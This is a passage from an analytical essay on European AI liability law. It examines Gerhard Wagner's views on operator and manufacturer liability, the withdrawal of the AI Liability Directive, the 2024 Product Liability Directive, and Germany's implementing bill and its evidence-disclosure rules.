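Wagner names Hacker and Gerald Spindler, a German specialist in technology law, among those who called for strict liability for operators. Hacker would impose it only where harm is never a legitimate result, as when a robot runs into someone, and would keep rebuttable presumptions for scoring systems.

Herbert Zech, another law professor in Berlin, agrees with Wagner that liability should give incentives to whoever can control the risk. Wagner cites him on the possible future need for liability without a defect. Zech suggests that social insurance might be needed where it is no longer clear who controls the risk.

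The basic argument for strict liability is that better access to evidence helps only if somebody has done something wrong. Suppose the robot has the better sensor and the company has followed the manual, but the robot still injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian could get every document from both companies and find that neither had breached a duty. Claims based on fault and on product liability would both fail. Under strict liability, the injury would count as a cost of running delivery robots, and a business that profits from them would have to pay.

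The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, wanted strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose AI systems (those with many possible uses). It argued that liability encourages organisations to develop safer technology and can increase public trust. This argument is compatible with the control principle, since the institute wanted to encourage AI developers in particular to make their products safer. The institute differs from Wagner mainly on whether a developer should pay when there is no defect.

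In July 2025, the European Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study its legal affairs committee had requested. The study recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator, so that Member States do not each develop different rules. With a single operator, the injured person would also not have to work out which of several companies was to blame.

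Wagner's objection to operator liability applies to this proposal only if the operator is the user. In the Parliament's 2020 draft, a manufacturer that kept supplying data and services could also be an operator, and strict liability for that manufacturer would be close to what Wagner was willing to consider for the future. The study's concern about fragmentation is also reasonable, because under present national rules the robot's victim might get compensation in France and nothing in Germany.

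#### How much control do professional users have?

Part of the disagreement is factual and concerns how much control users have. Wagner's comparison with bus passengers suits a private person riding in an autonomous car, but a company that runs a fleet of robots is more like the bus company, because it chooses the robots, decides where and when they run, and can take them off the street. The draft AI Act also gives professional users duties to monitor a high-risk system and suspend its use, which would make no sense if they had no control.

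Wagner draws the opposite conclusion from the same duties. He is probably right about what the robot does from one second to the next, but the company decides where to send it, and a robot is more dangerous outside a school at eight in the morning than on an empty industrial estate. Under fault-based liability, the company is liable for that decision only if it was careless. The control principle therefore gives some support to strict liability for professional users.

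Wagner observed in 2025 that many consumer goods once made by European companies now come from China and other countries outside the EU. Manufacturers outside the EU must name a representative inside it, whom an injured person can sue under the 2024 directive. In his 2026 statement, Wagner warned that these representatives often act for many manufacturers and may not have enough money to pay claims, so he suggested compulsory liability insurance. Supporters of operator liability have a simpler solution, which is to make the company running the robot liable, since that company is usually easier to find.

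#### Deterrence or compensation?

The other part of the disagreement, about what liability is for, is much older than AI. Wagner traces it to Roger Traynor, a California judge who argued in 1944 that manufacturers should pay for harm from defective products because they can insure against it and spread the cost through prices. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge of the 1985 directive, took up this idea, but industry resisted and the directive became a compromise. Its recitals referred to liability without fault, but courts had to judge a product by the circumstances at the time it came onto the market, and manufacturers could escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered then.

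Traynor reasoned that it is better for every customer to pay a little more than for one pedestrian to bear a large loss. Wagner is more interested in using liability to prevent harm than in using it as a kind of insurance. He wrote that there is no argument for operator liability if the liability system is designed for deterrence. Someone who cares mainly about compensation can accept most of what he says about control and still want operators to be strictly liable.

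### Has Wagner changed his mind?

There is no sign that Wagner objected to basing AI liability on fault. In 2024 he said that operators' liability was "not altogether dead", because the proposed AI Liability Directive also applied to users, and repeated that the Commission had been right to concentrate on manufacturers. In February 2025 he made the same argument in German, under the heading *Haftung folgt Kontrolle* ("liability follows control").

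In his April 2026 statement on the German law implementing the 2024 directive, Wagner did not discuss operator liability, but he opposed making manufacturers' liability stricter. Under German law, manufacturers can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have detected given the state of science and technology at the time. The 2024 directive allows Germany to remove this defence only for particular categories of products. Wagner advised against doing so because he knew of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer had used the defence successfully, and because he thought any change should apply to all products.

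Past cases are a limited guide because self-learning systems may develop faults that are much harder to foresee than those of older products. According to the Bundestag's record of the parliamentary hearing on 13 April 2026, the expert Felix Methmann warned that some consumers would get nothing because manufacturers would successfully invoke this defence. He suggested collective compensation schemes so that individual customers would not have to bear extreme risks alone. Wendehorst said that AI liability might have been a reason for Germany to go further than the directive where EU law allowed it. Wagner, in his opening remarks, called the directive a very successful piece of legislation overall.

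## How did Wagner respond to the withdrawal?

In April 2026 Wagner told the German parliament that the EU had been right to give up the AI Liability Directive, a view he had formed before the Commission acted. He said this in one sentence of a long statement about another law. He devoted much more of the statement to the alternative he prefers, a right to evidence in all civil cases, whether or not they involve AI.

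### The end of the proposal

The proposal made little progress. Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, waited for the AI Act before dealing with the proposal, and resumed work when the European Commission sent its revised text in July 2024. The governments held only preliminary discussions. In December 2024, members of Parliament's legal affairs committee disagreed about whether the EU needed to harmonise AI liability. The committee still held a hearing on 30 January 2025, and Axel Voss planned a draft report for June, with a vote of the whole Parliament in February 2026.

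The Commission didn't wait for that. On 11 February 2025, twelve days after the hearing, it listed the directive among the proposals it intended to withdraw, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a blog post by an association of private international lawyers, the Commission also said it would consider a revised proposal or some other approach. Neither Parliament nor the governments had voted, so the Commission was predicting that they wouldn't agree. The prediction was plausible because many Member States had doubts.

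The formal withdrawal took another eight months. The Commission approved it on 16 July 2025 and published the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), on 6 October. The notice covers about thirty proposals, including the AI liability directive and old plans on electronic privacy.

### Wagner's view before and after

Wagner published his long article on the 2024 directive on 1 February 2025, ten days before the Commission announced the withdrawal. He treated AI-specific liability as an ongoing project, which the newly elected Parliament had resumed after a pause. He expected the AI Liability Directive to matter mainly for discrimination, other violations of personality rights and pure economic loss, and he saw no good reason to adopt it.

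Wagner argued that Germany's General Equal Treatment Act already has a liability rule for discrimination that works well and applies to AI too. He also argued that personality rights should remain a matter for national law, because courts have to balance competing interests under the constitution.

The argument about equality law covers only Germany, but the directive was for all 27 EU countries. The other countries also have equality laws, because EU directives require them, but Wagner doesn't discuss how well those laws work. The German act also mainly targets the employer or business that treats someone unequally. The rejected job applicant could use it against the employer, but probably not against the developer, who has the training data.

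The argument about personality rights is a good reason to leave the balancing to national courts, but the directive would have done so. If a chatbot falsely accused a politician of taking bribes, whether the developer had to pay would depend on how a German court weighed reputation against freedom of expression. The directive would not have changed that. At most, it would have made it easier to prove that the developer's fault led to the accusation.

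Neither argument addresses pure economic loss. Wagner's 2022 warning about indeterminate liability may explain the omission, but he was warning against creating new claims, which the directive did not do.

Wagner (2026) endorsed the withdrawal in his statement on the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, the German government's bill to implement the 2024 Product Liability Directive. He wrote that product liability would not cover some of the harm caused by software, and by AI in particular. He added that EU lawmakers had recognised this and planned a second directive, but had since given it up "zu Recht" ("rightly"). The footnote cites an editorial he wrote for a 2024 issue of *Recht Digital*, a German journal on law and digital technology, months before the Commission decided to withdraw the proposal. The remark therefore repeats an opinion he already held,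 and it is too brief to be a detailed assessment of the withdrawal.

### Dangerous advice from a chatbot

Just before that sentence, Wagner discusses liability for false information, which he thinks has become much more important because of chatbots. He starts with *Krone*, a 2021 judgment of the Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had printed a tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a painful skin reaction. The Court held that the publisher was not liable under the 1985 directive, because the directive covered products and not services, and wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

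The 2024 directive covers some digital services, which weakens that reasoning. But under its recital 13, information still isn't a product, so Wagner expects the same result for AI. On this reading, someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's grossly wrong medical advice has no product liability claim. Software that controls an insulin pump is a product, however, so a patient can use product liability if the pump delivers the wrong dose.

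Wagner calls the exclusion right and important, again because he considers product liability unsuited to balancing competing interests, here freedom of information and personality rights. The Court's Advocate General had made the same point in *Krone*. The argument fits false accusations better than false medical advice. The newspaper reader in *Krone* complained of a physical injury, and courts routinely decide what level of safety people can expect in injury cases. Press freedom is still a reason for caution when a newspaper prints advice, but its weight is less obvious when a company sells a chatbot that answers health questions.

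The example also counts against Wagner's 2022 claim that the AI Liability Directive would play no role in injury claims against manufacturers. The chatbot's victim has a physical injury that product liability doesn't cover, so they need national tort law, where the directive was supposed to help.

The directive might not have helped much, though. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so the victim couldn't have asked for a disclosure order. The exclusion for AI systems that only advise a human would probably have applied too.

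Wagner considers tort law the right instrument for protecting personality rights against AI. He adds that Germany could not extend product liability to these rights, because the 2024 Product Liability Directive fully harmonises its field.

Wagner now prefers tort law for business data as well. In 2022 he criticised the exclusion of business data from product liability, but in 2026 he welcomed it. Manufacturers have to make their products resistant to cyberattacks, and if malware got in and destroyed business customers' data, the claims could be enormous. He would rather rely on fault-based liability while he waits to see what the courts do.

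### Evidence in every civil case

Leaving these harms to tort law brings back the problem of proof, and on this problem Wagner is more ambitious than the Commission was. Section 19 of the German bill lets a court order the defendant in a product liability case to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made the claim plausible. The EU added a matching duty for claimants during the negotiations. German law already gives similar rights to disclosure to owners of patents and copyrights, victims of cartels and some investors, but not to people hurt in road accidents. Wagner thinks that even someone who sues a manufacturer under general tort law instead of the new act apparently has no such right.

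Wagner calls it absurd to treat patents and cartels as so much more important than the most serious personal injuries. The piecemeal approach also forces the Bundestag to keep writing new disclosure rules, and an EU directive on supply chains already requires the next set. He wants a single right to evidence in the Code of Civil Procedure that applies in every civil case, subject to legitimate interests in secrecy.

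To protect trade secrets, Wagner proposes an in camera procedure, in which a party would show its confidential documents only to the court and to neutral people such as experts. The opposing party would not see them, and its lawyers might not either. The bill instead uses the existing rules for trade secret disputes, which follow an EU requirement to give access to at least one person from each side, plus their lawyers. Wagner points out that this requirement applies only to lawsuits about trade secrets themselves, so Germany is free to choose a stricter procedure for product liability.

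Wagner admits that his procedure restricts the injured person's right to be heard, but he thinks it also helps them enforce their claim. This trade-off seems fairly reasonable in AI cases, because most claimants would need an expert to make sense of training data anyway. But a claimant whose lawyer can't see the documents will find it hard to tell the expert what to look for, or to challenge the expert's conclusions.

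Wagner doesn't want a right to evidence before a lawsuit, although the 2024 directive lets Member States create one and the AI Liability Directive would have included one. He sees little practical need for it, because a manufacturer that knows a court can order disclosure has a reason to show favourable documents early and discourage a hopeless claim. If the manufacturer refuses, he says, the claimant should sue at once and get the order then. (He cites his 2025 article in the business law journal *ZIP*.) This is good advice for people with a strong case, but riskier for someone who needs the documents to find out whether they have a case and would have to pay the manufacturer's costs if they lost.

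Until the Bundestag passes a general reform, people who sue in tort over AI are in the position that Wagner criticises. Under the new act, someone injured by a defective delivery robot can ask the court to order disclosure from its manufacturer. The job applicant who sues the developer of hiring software in tort has no such right, though the AI Liability Directive would have provided one. German judges can order a party to produce a document that one side has referred to, but that power is narrower and more discretionary.

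Wagner's reform would help far more people than the directive, including victims of accidents that have nothing to do with AI. But he called for it in 2026, after the EU had given up on the more limited directive. His statement also doesn't propose extending the presumption of causation to tort claims. Someone who obtained the documents and found poor training data would still have to prove that the data led to the harmful output.

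### Critics and supporters of the withdrawal

Voss, a prominent critic of the withdrawal, complained that companies would now face legal uncertainty and 27 national liability regimes, which small firms in particular would struggle with. Civil society groups wrote to the Commission in April 2025 that people harmed by AI would find it harder to get redress.

Technology industry groups welcomed the decision, and part of Parliament agreed. In May 2025, while the European Commission was still preparing the formal withdrawal, Parliament's internal market committee called a directive premature and unnecessary at that stage and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting the proposal. Voss might therefore have struggled to find a majority even if the Commission had not withdrawn it.

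Wagner's 2022 article already contained a decent answer to Voss's complaints. Companies would have faced 27 regimes even with the directive, since it left most of liability law to the Member States. Wagner had also expected it to increase legal uncertainty.

His answer on redress is weaker. In his 2026 statement, he asks only the German parliament to act, and a new rule in the German Code of Civil Procedure would not help someone who sues in Poland or Portugal. In his 2025 and 2026 writing on the directive, he hardly mentions people who lose only money, for instance because a scoring system wrongly refuses them a loan. His general right to evidence would help them in Germany, but like the directive, it would do so only if national law gives them a claim.

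### The new product liability rules

The law that Wagner relies on instead is about to take effect. Member States have until 9 December 2026 to implement the 2024 directive. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag would vote on the German act on 8 October. The Bundestag passed it that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules apply from 9 December and exempt open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

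Business groups had opposed parts of the bill. In a statement that the Bundestag (2026) published for the April hearing, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected to the disclosure rules on grounds of procedural fairness. Wagner thought such complaints came too late because the EU had already decided in favour of disclosure, and Germany had to implement the directive without correcting it.

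Wagner did find one contradiction in the directive that could matter for AI. Under one provision, a product that breaks mandatory safety rules is defective, while under another the court only presumes a defect, which the manufacturer can disprove. The German bill repeats the contradiction, and Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve it. Until then, a manufacturer that has broken a safety duty won't know whether it can still defend itself by showing that its product was safe.

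The new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so the old law will continue to govern claims over many AI systems already in use. Some countries will also miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has implemented it, so claimants in Austria may have to wait longer for the new right to evidence.
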